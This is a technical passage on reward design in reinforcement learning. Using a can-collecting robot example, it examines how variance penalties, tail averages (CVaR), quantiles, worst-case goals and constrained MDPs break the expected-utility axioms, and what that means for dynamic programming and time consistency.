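Bowling and colleagues discuss an example of this kind, in which the first reward is randomly 0 or 1, the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and variance is heavily penalized. They point out that the best policy depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward can make this policy optimal if the agent's state doesn't record that first reward. They conclude that the example violates temporal γ-indifference, the extra axiom for Markov rewards, and that augmenting the state solves the problem.

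Augmenting the state cannot remove the contradiction between the two inequalities for u in the calculation above, because the histories (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) already record both rewards and independence still fails.

In one respect this goal does not even need memory. If a transition t with a fixed reward ρ comes before a lottery A, the mean rises by ρ and the variance stays the same:

$$V(t \cdot A) = \rho + V(A).$$

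The variance goal therefore satisfies Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom, which requires that putting the same transition in front of two lotteries never changes which is better.

Temporal γ-indifference fails because it compares mixtures, as Bowling and colleagues say. Let t have a reward of 1. If A is a certain return of 1 and B is an even chance of 0 or 2, the axiom holds only with γ(t) = 1. If B is instead a certain return of 0, it holds only with γ(t) of about 0.06. No single discount satisfies both cases. Bowling and colleagues also prove that for goals satisfying the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with any non-negative multiplier. The variance-penalized goal is memoryless but violates temporal γ-indifference, so it must break one of the four axioms, in this case independence.

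Their diagnosis would be correct for a designer who wants the robot to finish the day with exactly one can. That goal is an expected utility, with 1 for a total of one can and 0 for any other total, and the robot needs to remember only the running total. When the morning's can is random, this goal has the same best policy as the variance goal. When the morning's can is certain, the best policies differ, because the robot should leave the second can if the goal is exactly one, but picking it up scores higher under the variance goal. State augmentation therefore gives one-environment recovery of the variance goal, but not full recovery.

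### A reward for one known environment

There is a systematic way to find a reward for a known environment. For any number m,

$$E[(G-m)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(G) + (E[G]-m)^2.$$

The left side is smallest when m equals the mean, and it is then equal to the variance. So −Var(G) is the maximum over m of $-E[(G-m)^2]$, and the goal becomes

$$V = \max_m\, E\big[\,G - 4(G-m)^2\,\big].$$

For each fixed m, the expression in square brackets is an ordinary utility. The best policy in the example has a mean of 1, so the designer should set m = 1. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −4, 1 and −2. Doing the opposite of what happened in the morning gives an average utility of 1, always picking up gives −0.5, and the other two policies do worse. With the running total in the state, the change-in-utility reward is 5 for the first can and −3 for the second.

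The same reward gives the wrong policy when the morning's can is certain. The robot leaves the second can because the reward is −2 for two cans and 1 for one, although the goal ranks two cans above one. Setting m = 2 corrects this, but the designer has to know which environment the robot is in to choose m. If q is the probability of a can in the morning, "always pick up" scores 1 + q − 4q(1 − q) under the goal and "opposite" scores 1. The better policy under the goal therefore changes from "opposite" to "always pick up" when q passes 3/4, but a robot with m = 1 never switches.

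The method works for any goal that is a maximum of expected utilities. Suppose a goal scores every lottery by

$$V(A) = \max_k E_A[u_k]$$

for some collection of utility functions $u_k$. Let $A^*$ be the best lottery that the environment makes available, and let $u_{k^*}$ be a utility function that attains the maximum for $A^*$. For any other available lottery B,

$$E_B[u_{k^*}] \;\le\; V(B) \;\le\; V(A^*) \;=\; E_{A^*}[u_{k^*}].$$

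The first inequality holds because $V(B)$ is a maximum over all the goal's utility functions, including $u_{k^*}$. The second holds because $A^*$ is best for the goal. So $A^*$ also maximises the expected value of $u_{k^*}$. Conversely, if $B$ ties with $A^*$ on $u_{k^*}$, the same inequalities force $V(B) = V(A^*)$, so every policy that maximises the expected value of $u_{k^*}$ is also best for the goal.

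Mixing never helps under goals of this form, because a mixture's score is at most the average of the scores of its parts. The same is true of the tail average, which averages only the worst outcomes. For a goal that is a minimum of expected utilities, the first inequality is reversed and the proof fails.

Maximizing over m helps the designer find the best policy, whereas rewarding the agent for following that policy requires already knowing it. For each m, the designer solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the running total in the state, then keeps the m with the highest result. The designer has to compare all values of m, not stop at the first one that equals the mean of the policy it produces. For example, at m = 1.5 one can has utility 0 and two cans have utility 1, so the robot always picks up. Its mean is then 1.5, which matches m, but its score is only 0.5.

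Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, even in a known environment, finding a policy that meets given limits on the mean and the variance is NP-hard, so no fast general method is expected. In their proof, a run ends immediately with a return of 0 half of the time. Otherwise the agent passes through n states and gains or loses a fixed whole number $r_i$ in each. A policy with zero variance exists only if the agent can choose the signs so that the numbers cancel, which means splitting them into two groups with equal sums, a standard NP-hard problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give exact algorithms, but these take longer as the rewards get larger, because the total reward so far can take more values.

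They also show that randomising between two policies can help an agent when variance is capped, but with a variance penalty it never beats the better of the two. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky action has a mean reward of 1 and a variance of 1. If the variance may not exceed 1/2, an agent that picks one action for certain must choose the safe one. If it instead takes the risky action with probability 1/4, it stays within the cap and averages 0.25.

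### When the afternoon comes

At the start of the day, the robot's best plan is to leave the second can if it gets the first can in the morning. Suppose it does get the first can, and then applies its goal again to its remaining options. The first can is now certain, so picking up the second scores 2 and leaving it scores 1, and the robot picks it up. The goal is dynamically inconsistent because this choice contradicts the original plan. A robot that replans in this way always picks up the second can, and that policy, evaluated at the start of the day, scores 0.5 instead of the original plan's 1.

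*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) traces the clash to a property that averages have and variances lack. The overall mean is the average of the means in the separate branches, but the overall variance has an extra term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = E[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[G \mid X]).$$

When the robot always picks up, its total is certain once it knows X, so the first term is zero. The whole variance of 0.25 comes from the difference between a total of 1 after an empty morning and 2 after a good one. A robot that considers only what can still happen this afternoon ignores that difference.

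Dynamic programming has the same limitation, because it finds the best choice in each branch separately and then averages the results. In 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* still described optimising mean and variance in changing random systems as a long-standing open problem.

The clash extends beyond variance penalties. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) presents a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond about agents that face a sequence of choices. Its two main conditions are *consistency*, which means that the agent's whole strategy leads to the lottery it ranks highest, and *consequentialism*, which here means that a choice depends only on the options that remain, not on the larger decision problem. An agent that satisfies both, and whose preferences are continuous and favour higher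 chances of better prizes, must maximise expected utility.

The robot's day illustrates the main step of the proof. In one problem, an agent chooses between A and B. In a second, it faces the same choice with probability p and otherwise receives C. Consequentialism requires an agent that picks A in the first problem to pick A in the second if it gets the choice. Consistency then requires the resulting mixture of A and C to be at least as good as the mixture of B and C, which is the independence axiom. A robot with a variance penalty violates independence, so it must give up one of the two conditions, either by abandoning its plan in the afternoon or by letting the empty morning that didn't happen affect what it does.

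### Paying for a plan that was free

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a money pump that goes back to Hammond (1988) to argue that violating independence is irrational. It requires an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The robot has these preferences when A is (1,1), B is (1,0) and C is (0,1).

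Before the morning, a trader offers to lock in the "opposite" policy for a fee of 0.1. If the robot accepts, its return will be 0.9 whatever happens. If it refuses, it can still choose in the afternoon, but it predicts that after a good morning it would pick up the second can. Refusing therefore amounts to the policy "always pick up", which scores only 0.5, so the robot pays. Yet it could have refused and followed the "opposite" policy anyway, by leaving the second can after a good morning, for a return of 1 whatever happened. The robot would have paid any fee below 0.5.

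The robot lost the fee even though it foresaw everything. An agent that does not look ahead would have refused to pay it and then departed from its plan in the afternoon.

To conclude that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its last choice, that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, and that preferences that force an agent to do so in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson also assumes *decision-tree separability*, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the decision problem that the agent can still reach. This assumption plays much the same role as consequentialism in Hammond's theorem, and most of the dispute is about whether to accept it.

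In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that different versions of independence need different assumptions to defend them. The variance goal is easy to argue against because it strictly reverses a preference, but a goal that prefers A to B and treats the two mixtures as equally good is harder to argue against. For that case, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one possible result of a lottery worse makes the lottery worse.

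### Keeping to the plan

A robot that refuses to pay the fee and leaves the can in the afternoon loses nothing to the trader. There are two ways to defend this behaviour.

Mark Machina rejects consequentialism. Gul and Lantto report his argument that a risk that has passed without materialising is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes the resulting rule, under which an agent's later preferences are its original ones, conditioned on the risks it has already borne. After a good morning, the robot would still count the empty morning that might have happened. Picking up the can would score 0.5 and leaving it would score 1, so the robot would leave it. Its later choice would then match its plan, so the trader would have nothing to sell it.

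In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher McClennen defends *resolute choice*, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise choose differently. He sets out conditions on choice over time that together imply independence. He argues that these conditions can conflict and that weakening them undermines the usual case for expected utility.

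Gustafsson asks what keeps a resolute agent to its plan. If the agent still prefers, all things considered, to depart from the plan, then following it means acting against its own preferences. If the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it avoids exploitation only by giving up the preferences in question, which suggests that they were flawed. If adopting the plan removes the agent's ability to do anything else, the agent has an option that wasn't in the original problem, and taking it might have a downside. An agent could also care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers that irrational once the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

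These objections are more serious for a person than for a robot. A designer can compute and install a policy in advance, so the robot never reconsiders its goal in the afternoon. The reward with m = 1 also gives the robot a new preference, since after a good morning a second can earns a reward of −3. In Gustafsson's terms this is a change of preferences, and the objection would be that the variance goal cannot guide the robot without help. That is a fair description, but it gives no reason to think the resulting policy is bad. The designer's problem is that the installed m may be wrong for the environment.

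Machina's position also seems stronger when the runs that "might have happened" do happen elsewhere. If a factory makes a thousand components with the same policy, some of them actually have the unlucky start, and the spread in outcomes is a property of the batch. In a single run, the unlucky branch is only a possibility, which makes it harder to explain why the robot should leave a can because of it.

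Gul and Lantto look for a compromise between Hammond and Machina. They study preferences that satisfy *betweenness*, which requires that if two lotteries are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. This is weaker than independence. They prove that, for consistent agents with continuous preferences that favour higher chances of better prizes, betweenness holds if and only if each decision problem has a utility function for which the agent's best strategies are exactly those that maximise expected utility. The function may differ between problems. These preferences therefore allow a stricter form of one-environment recovery, in which the reward has exactly the same best policies as the goal.

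The variance goal violates betweenness. If a can appears in the morning with probability 3/4, "opposite" and "always pick up" both score 1, but an even mixture of these policies scores only 0.44. Any reward that made both policies optimal would also make their mixture optimal, so no reward can match the goal's set of best policies exactly. Under the reward with m = 1, only "opposite" is optimal, so the bad mixture is excluded.

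### How much independence an optimal policy needs

The robot's replanning problem is also a question of whether there is a policy that the goal ranks best at the start of the day and at every later point. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) call a policy optimal only if, from every history that can occur in the environment, it leads to a lottery over complete trajectories at least as good as any other policy's.

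Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that such a policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps, choosing between actions $a^0$ and $a^1$ at each. After the first step, it sees one of two observations with equal probability. The history h consists of taking $a^0$ first and then seeing a particular one of these observations. If every trajectory in a lottery begins with h, the lottery's score is the expected number of times the agent takes $a^1$. Any other lottery's score is the negative of that number.

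At the start, no policy can guarantee that h will occur, so the best policy must avoid $a^1$ throughout. But once h has occurred, all the remaining lotteries begin with h and the agent should take $a^1$, so no policy is best at both points. The variance goal is another example, since only "opposite" is best at the start of the robot's day and only picking up the can is best after a good morning.

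Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always exists if the goal is complete, transitive and weakly independent over the trajectories that can occur. They assume finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps, but they allow the environment to depend on the whole history. Under these conditions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action after a given history.

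The proof builds the policy backwards from the last decision, where each action leads to a known lottery. Since there are finitely many actions, completeness and transitivity ensure that one of them is at least as good as all the others. The policy picks that action, and the proof repeats the argument one step earlier.

Weak independence is needed to show that the best choices in each branch together form the best policy overall. Any rival policy leads to a mixture of branches. We can replace these one at a time with the branches that the constructed policy would produce. Each new branch is at least as good as the one it replaces, so by weak independence the mixture never gets worse, and the rival policy can't be better. With the variance goal, the mixture can get worse. Replacing (1,0) with (1,1) improves the branch after a good morning but lowers the score of the whole day from 1 to 0.5.

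The theorem also provides a simple test of whether a policy is optimal. A policy passes, and is therefore optimal, if after every history following it is at least as good as taking any other single action and then returning to it. The Bellman equations, the standard conditions for an optimal policy in reinforcement learning, are the special case of this test in which a reward expresses the goal. The test is unreliable for the variance goal, because "always pick up" passes it after both kinds of morning but scores half as much as "opposite" at the start of the day.

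The result shows that completeness, transitivity and weak independence are enough for an optimal policy that the agent never has reason to abandon. A designer who wants to express the goal as expected reward also needs continuity and the other direction of independence, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Some goals allow an optimal policy of this kind but cannot be expressed as expected reward. One is the two-trajectory goal that treats any chance of the good trajectory as equal to certainty. Colaço Carr and colleagues add a goal that uses a second objective only to break ties, and another that ranks every lottery with a chance of some unacceptable event below every lottery without such a chance.

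## Goals about the worst outcomes

A variance penalty counts lucky days against the robot as well as unlucky ones, which is why it could favor leaving a can on the floor. A designer who fears only the bad days can score a policy by its lowest returns instead. The *tail average*, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean return over a chosen fraction of outcomes at the bottom, such as the worst half or the worst 5 percent. A *quantile* goal scores a policy by the highest return it meets or exceeds with a required probability, such as 95 percent. A *worst-case* goal scores it by the lowest return that has any chance of occurring.

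The tail average is the most popular of these. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call it a gold standard in banking regulation. They also give the example of planning a surgical path to an organ, where the shortest route is a bad one if it runs too close to an artery.

Each of these goals gives every lottery a single score, so each is complete and transitive. They differ in whether they satisfy independence and continuity.

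### Which axioms fail

Suppose lottery A returns 2 for certain, and lottery B returns 0 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. Under the tail average over the worst half, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, because B's worst half contains equal amounts of 0s and 3s. A is therefore better. Mixing each lottery evenly with a sure return of 10 puts the 10s in the better half, so the worst half contains the whole of A or the whole of B. The mixture with A still scores 2, but the mixture with B scores B's ordinary mean, 2.25. This reverses the order, so the tail average violates even weak independence.

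Continuity holds because, as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the tail average of $pA + (1-p)C$ moves from C's score to A's without jumping, so it passes through every score in between.

For the quantile goal, a policy's score is the highest return it reaches with probability at least 1/2. B now beats A, 3 to 2. If we mix each with a sure 0, keeping the original lottery with probability 0.6, the order again reverses. The mixture with A reaches 2 with probability 0.6, so it scores 2, while the mixture with B reaches 3 with probability only 0.45, so it scores 0. Continuity also fails, because a sure 2 ranks between a sure 3 and a sure 0, but every mixture of 3 and 0 scores either 3 or 0, so none matches the sure 2.

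Maximizing a quantile of the return is easy to confuse with maximizing the probability of reaching a target return. That probability is an expected utility, so maximizing it breaks neither axiom. A quantile is not an average, and the designer fixes a probability and compares returns instead of fixing a return and comparing probabilities.

A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes worse than it are. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, compare a sure cost of 0.5 with an even chance of a cost of 0 or 2. Their quantile criterion at one half assigns the gamble a cost of 0 and so ranks it above the sure cost, although the average cost in the gamble's worst half is 2.

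The worst-case score of a mixture is the lower of its two parts' scores. If A's worst case is at least as good as B's, then A mixed with C scores at least as high as B mixed with C, so weak independence holds. The reverse direction fails because a sure 3 is better than a sure 2, but both score 0 once mixed with a sure 0. Continuity fails because a mixture of 3 and 0 scores 0 if 0 has any chance of occurring and 3 otherwise, so no mixture ties with a sure 2.

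| Goal | Weak independence | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching a target | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Tail average | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Quantile | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Worst case | Holds | Fails | Fails |

So no history-dependent reward can fully recover the tail average, the quantile or the worst case. The tail average equals the ordinary mean when the share of outcomes it covers is 100 percent, and it approaches the worst case as that share shrinks to zero. It violates independence at any share below 100 percent but violates continuity only in the limit.

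### From a tail average to a reward

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that makes the tail average much easier to handle. For the worst share α,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta \left( \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[(\eta - G)^+\big] \right),$$

where $(\eta - G)^+$ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold η, or zero if there is no shortfall. Raising η by a small amount gains that amount and costs it $P(G < \eta)/\alpha$ times over. This is worth doing until the probability of falling short reaches α, so the best η sits at the edge of the tail.

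For lottery B and the worst half, the expression is η − 2 × ¼η = η/2 for η between 0 and 3, and 4.5 − η above 3. Its maximum is 1.5, at η = 3, as before. For the mixture of B with a sure 10, the expression equals 2.25 at every η from 3 to 10.

For any fixed η, the expression in brackets is an expected utility. The tail average is the maximum of these expected utilities over η, so the argument we used to find a reward for the variance goal in a single known environment also applies here. Bäuerle and Ott worked out the method in 2011, for costs instead of rewards.

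In the earlier example, the robot starts its day with an even chance of getting no cans or two. It then chooses between waiting, which yields one can for certain, and searching, which has a 0.4 chance of yielding three. The designer now wants to maximize the tail average over the worst half of outcomes.

The designer starts by fixing a threshold, say η = 3. All that matters now is the expected shortfall below three cans. This depends on the morning's result, so the designer adds the number of cans collected so far to the state. (Bäuerle and Ott store what remains of the threshold, which carries the same information. With discounting, they also divide the remainder by the discount factor at each step.)

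We then solve this ordinary problem backwards. After an empty morning, waiting leaves the robot two cans short, while searching leaves it 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 short on average, so it should search. After a good morning, waiting leaves no shortfall and searching leaves an average shortfall of 0.6, so it should wait. The expected shortfall over the day is 0.9, and the score is 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2.

Finally, the designer repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the one with the highest score:

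| η | After an empty morning | After a good morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait | Either | 1.0 |
| 2 | Wait | Either | 1.0 |
| 3 | Search | Wait | 1.2 |
| 4 | Search | Wait | 0.2 |

For each policy, the score is a concave function of η, but the maximum over policies need not be concave. In this example, the maximum stays at 1.0 from η = 1 to η = 2.5 before rising to its peak at η = 3, so a search that moves uphill in small steps could stop too early in the last step of the method.

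Bäuerle and Ott prove that, for a fixed threshold, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and how much of the threshold remains. They also prove that a best threshold exists, under technical conditions that include bounded costs. In their numerical example, a repeated casino game, more risk aversion narrows the distribution of final capital and makes ruin less likely.

With η = 3, the robot earns a reward of 2 for each of the first three cans and nothing for later cans. This is one-environment recovery in the strict sense, because every policy that is optimal for this reward has the best tail average. But η, and so the reward, depends on the environment. If every morning were empty, waiting would have a tail average of 1 and searching 0, so the designer would want the robot to wait. The robot would still search, because a 0.4 chance of three cans gives an expected reward of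 2.4, while the single can from waiting gives 2. Searching after an empty morning gives the better tail average only while fewer than 5/9 of mornings are empty, and the robot cannot adjust its rewards to that fraction.

Quantile and worst-case goals also allow one-environment recovery, using a reward for reaching a target return z. For a quantile goal, let z be the best quantile score available in the environment. Some policy reaches z with at least the required probability, so any policy that maximises the probability of reaching z does too. For a worst-case goal, let z be the best return that any policy can guarantee. A policy that maximises the probability of reaching z then reaches it for certain. On the robot's day, that guaranteed return is one can. With a reward for a return of at least one can, the robot correctly waits after an empty morning. In an office where every morning brings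 two cans, the same reward would leave it indifferent between waiting and searching.

### The plan after an empty morning

The robot's best policy is odd because it has the robot gamble on exactly the bad days, even though the goal depends only on how bad days turn out. If the robot reapplied the goal after an empty morning, it would wait, because waiting has a tail average of 1 and searching has a tail average of 0. It would also wait after a good morning. A robot that replans in this way always waits, which gives a tail average of 1 over the whole day, compared with 1.2 for the best policy.

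*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the prevailing approach among practitioners as reapplying a risk measure to whatever remains. It warns that this can produce a reversal, where one option looks riskier than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow but less risky today.

The reversal occurs because the robot keeps the share α at one half after an empty morning, when it should raise it to one. Seen from the start of the day, the days with empty mornings are the worst half. After an empty morning, all possible afternoons therefore belong to the tail, and the robot should maximize their ordinary mean, which is 1.2 for searching and 1 for waiting. If it keeps using one half, it is protecting itself against the worst quarter of days.

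Bäuerle and Ott point out that the plan becomes consistent if the designer treats η rather than α as the measure of caution. After an empty morning the robot still needs three cans, and searching is still the best way to limit the expected shortfall. This agrees with the axioms, because the goal is an expected utility when η is fixed.

### A popular shortcut that fails

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed that the planner track the changing share instead of the running total. The share always lies between 0 and 1, while a planner that keeps the running total in the state may have to handle an unbounded continuous range. Many later algorithms built on their idea.

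Their starting point is a correct formula for the tail average of a fixed policy. Suppose the first step leads to branch i with probability $p_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{y} \sum_i \frac{p_i y_i}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y_i}(G \mid i), \qquad \sum_i p_i y_i = \alpha,$$

where $y_i$, between 0 and 1, is the share of branch i that counts as part of the tail. The minimum finds the most damaging way to divide the tail among the branches. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues chose the best action separately for each branch and each share, and then took the minimum.

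Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the range of shares. In their counterexample, the agent receives 10 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The tail average over the worst half is 0 for the policy that takes the sure 0 and −14 for the policy that gambles. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the shortcut computes 4.

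To derive the 4, let ζ be the fraction of the tail that comes from the branch with the choice. The sure 0 then gives 10 − 10ζ, and the gamble gives the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50. The shortcut takes the better action at each ζ and then finds the ζ that gives the lowest value. This is 0.6, where both actions give 4. But a real policy can't switch actions in response to ζ. If the agent always takes the sure 0, the lowest value is 0, at ζ = 1. If it always gambles, the lowest value is −14, at ζ = 0.4.

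The error invalidates optimality claims in several papers, and Hau and colleagues note that it also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. It doesn't affect the formula for evaluating a fixed policy, or methods that keep the running reward in the state, like Bäuerle and Ott's. A similar decomposition works for quantiles, even though they break more axioms than the tail average, because the formula for a quantile takes a maximum over ways of dividing the tail, and two maximisations can be done in either order.

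The shortcut was appealing partly because a single computation would yield the best policy for every initial share. Godbout and Durand prove that no algorithm can do this in general. In a version of their counterexample with three actions, initial shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different action in the same state. But the share is exactly 0.5 in all three cases when the agent reaches that state, so a policy based only on the state and the current share cannot choose the right action for each. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion.

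### What dynamic programming can optimise

All these difficulties come from planning backwards with a goal that isn't an average. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which goals about the return allow exact backward planning when the problem has a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and the state includes no record of past rewards. To make the test as generous as possible, they let the planner store the entire distribution of future returns for every state and action. At each state, the planner picks the action whose distribution scores best.

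Planning one state at a time works in every environment only if the goal passes two tests. First, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must never reverse a strict preference between them, because the planner chooses the action in each state without considering the other states. Second, adding the same constant to every return must never reverse a strict preference, because the planner ignores what the agent has already collected. If the goal's score is also continuous, so that small changes in the distribution of returns change it only slightly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a goal passing the first test is an expected utility. Only the mean and exponential utility also pass the second test.

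Among the goals in the table, the tail average and quantiles pass the test of adding a constant but fail the mixing test. The probability of reaching a target passes the mixing test, but it needs the running total because it fails the test of adding a constant.

The worst case passes both. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its score isn't continuous. A one-in-a-million chance of 0 barely changes the distribution but can change the score completely. Plain backward planning therefore finds the best worst-case policy without memory, although no reward can fully recover the goal. In the robot example, this policy waits after either kind of morning. The robot never has a reason to change its mind, as expected for a complete and transitive goal that satisfies weak independence.

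A tail average is easier to measure than to optimise. Marthe and colleagues prove that if a program approximates each distribution of returns by N points, the error in the tail average of a fixed policy is at most $H^2 \Delta / (2\alpha N)$, where H is the number of steps, Δ is the range of a single reward and α is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. They tested the bound with 1,000 points on a chain of 70 steps with coin-flip rewards. The errors in the 10 and 25 percent tail averages grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound does, but stayed well below it.

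Ávila Pires and colleagues study what changes when the state also includes the stock (the running total). Their method, *distributional dynamic programming*, stores a distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock. In problems with a fixed end and no discounting, it finds an optimal policy for any goal that satisfies one condition, essentially weak independence, after as many rounds of updating as the problem has steps. For any goal that violates this condition, there is an environment in which picking the best-scoring action at each step leads to a worse policy.

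A goal about the worst outcomes can go slightly beyond expected utility. One example scores 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, so any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable. No reward is equivalent to this goal, but distributional dynamic programming can optimise it.

In endless discounted problems, the guarantees require two more conditions. Multiplying every return by the discount must not reverse a preference, and the score must change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution (the proportionality condition). The remaining error then shrinks by a factor of γ in each round. But Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that every goal that satisfies both the mixing condition and the proportionality condition is an expected utility, so in this setting their guarantees cover only expected utilities. They leave open whether the proportionality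 condition is necessary, but they give a counterexample in which the goal is the probability of a positive return and the method can keep choosing policies that put off a reward forever.

The tail average fails the mixing condition, so Ávila Pires and colleagues first optimise the expected shortfall for all starting stocks at once, then choose the starting stock, −η. If the policy is within ε of the optimum for every starting stock and the search over stocks uses steps of size ε, the tail average is within 4ε of the best possible. The designer still has to decide how wide a range of stocks to search.

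They tried this with a neural network in a small grid. One corner gave a reward of 1. Another gave 3, but the agent could reach it only through a square that gave −2 half the time. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent with different values of α. With a small α it went to the safe corner, and as α grew it went to the risky one more often. The test was demanding because an unlucky trip to the risky corner still gives 3 − 2 = 1, and only the discount makes it slightly worse than the safe trip. In some runs the agent received no reward, which is bad at any α. Errors in the estimated returns had led the search to a starting stock at which all actions looked equally good, so the agent moved at random.

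The same approach can maximise the mean of the best outcomes, which is useful in a search for new algorithms, where one exceptional solution is valuable and failures do little harm. Results in the Atari game Pong suggest that the approach will be harder to scale up. When Ávila Pires and colleagues set a target discounted score of 2, the agent averaged 1.90, but with a target of 4 it averaged only 2.26. They also had to shorten episodes from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds, because discounting left later points with almost no influence on the total. The agent learned the task only after they relabelled its recorded experience with many different stocks. So far the network can optimise only expected utilities, so it cannot handle goals like the one about negative returns.

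### Nested risk measures

Another option is to change the goal so that backward planning is correct by definition. A *nested risk measure* applies a risk measure at every step to the values already computed for the next step. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* developed planning equations for such goals. With a nested tail average over the worst half, the robot first scores each afternoon, and waiting scores higher than searching after either kind of morning. The day's total is then 1 or 3, and the average over the worst half is 1. The robot plans to wait, and waiting still scores higher when the afternoon comes.

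Nesting is also nearly the only way to get time consistency. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, every time-consistent risk measure is a composition of one-step measures. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the nested form for agents that are unsure how their environment works, partly because risk measures of the total return generally have no planning equation.

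Nesting makes the numbers hard to understand, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) acknowledges. Moderate caution at each step compounds into extreme caution over a long run. Suppose the robot finds one can or none with equal probability in each of ten hours. The tail average of the day's total over the worst half of outcomes is about 3.8 cans. The nested version takes the worst half of each hour's outcomes, which is 0, so it scores the day as 0, and would do so even if the day had a thousand hours.

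A more basic problem is that the nested score depends on when chance settles the outcome. Lottery B returns 0 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. If a single draw settles the return, the nested score is 1.5. If a fair coin first decides between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 3, the probabilities of 0 and 3 are the same, but the nested score is 0. This is because the even chance scores 0, the return in its worst half, and the worst half of the coin toss is the side that leads to that even chance.

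If the trajectory doesn't record the first toss, this is one lottery over trajectories with two different scores. A nested measure therefore ranks trees of chance events, not lotteries over trajectories. This violates the assumption behind the notation for mixtures, that only the final probabilities matter, so the four axioms can't be stated for it in their usual form. A designer could make the axioms usable as a test again by recording every toss in the trajectory, so that each lottery has only one score. But whenever a single draw determines the whole trajectory, that score is the ordinary tail average, which again violates independence in the example with A, B and a sure 10.

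Choosing a different risk measure for each situation can reconcile the two approaches. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a given policy that no other policy uniformly improves on, and constructs one-step risk measures that make the policy time-consistent. One choice that works for the robot is the plain mean after an empty morning, and the tail average at the start of the day and after a good morning. Backward planning then gives the policy of searching after an empty morning and waiting after a good one, with a score of 1.2, as the original goal requires. But these measures, like the threshold η, suit one environment. If every morning were empty, they would make the robot search when the designer wants it to wait.

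## Limits on expected cost, fairness and diversity

Tail averages and quantiles score a policy by a single return, but a designer can also be cautious by limiting a second quantity. In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping another, usually a cost, within a limit. The limit applies to the average over all the runs a policy might produce, so an individual run may exceed it. Some definitions of fairness and diversity also depend on averages over runs, and they break the independence axiom for a similar reason.

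### A limit on complaints

Suppose the can-collecting robot has three ways to spend a day:

| History | Cans | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| a: search the corridor | 1 | 0 |
| b: search the busy kitchen | 10 | 1 |
| d: stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |

The designer wants as many cans as possible while averaging at most 0.5 complaints a day. Any lottery within the limit ranks above any lottery that exceeds it. Of two lotteries within the limit, the one with more cans on average ranks higher.

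History a is better than b, because getting b for certain means an average of one complaint, which is over the limit. Mixing each evenly with d reverses this order. The mixture of a and d averages 0.5 cans and no complaints, while the mixture of b and d averages 5 cans and 0.5 complaints. The second mixture is better because it has more cans and is just within the limit. This reversal violates even weak independence.

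The goal also violates continuity. It ranks a above d and d above b, so continuity requires some mixture of a and b to tie with d, but none does. If the probability of b is at most 0.5, the mixture stays within the limit and yields more than one can on average, so it beats d, and if the probability is higher, the mixture exceeds the limit and loses to d.

The order reverses because idle days lower the average number of complaints. A designer who thinks every complaint does the same harm should find this odd, since a day on the charger does nothing for the person who complained. That designer wants a fixed penalty per complaint, which an ordinary reward can express. A limit makes more sense when the average matters, for instance because a cleaning contract allows a certain number of complaints per year.

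### Why no fixed price works

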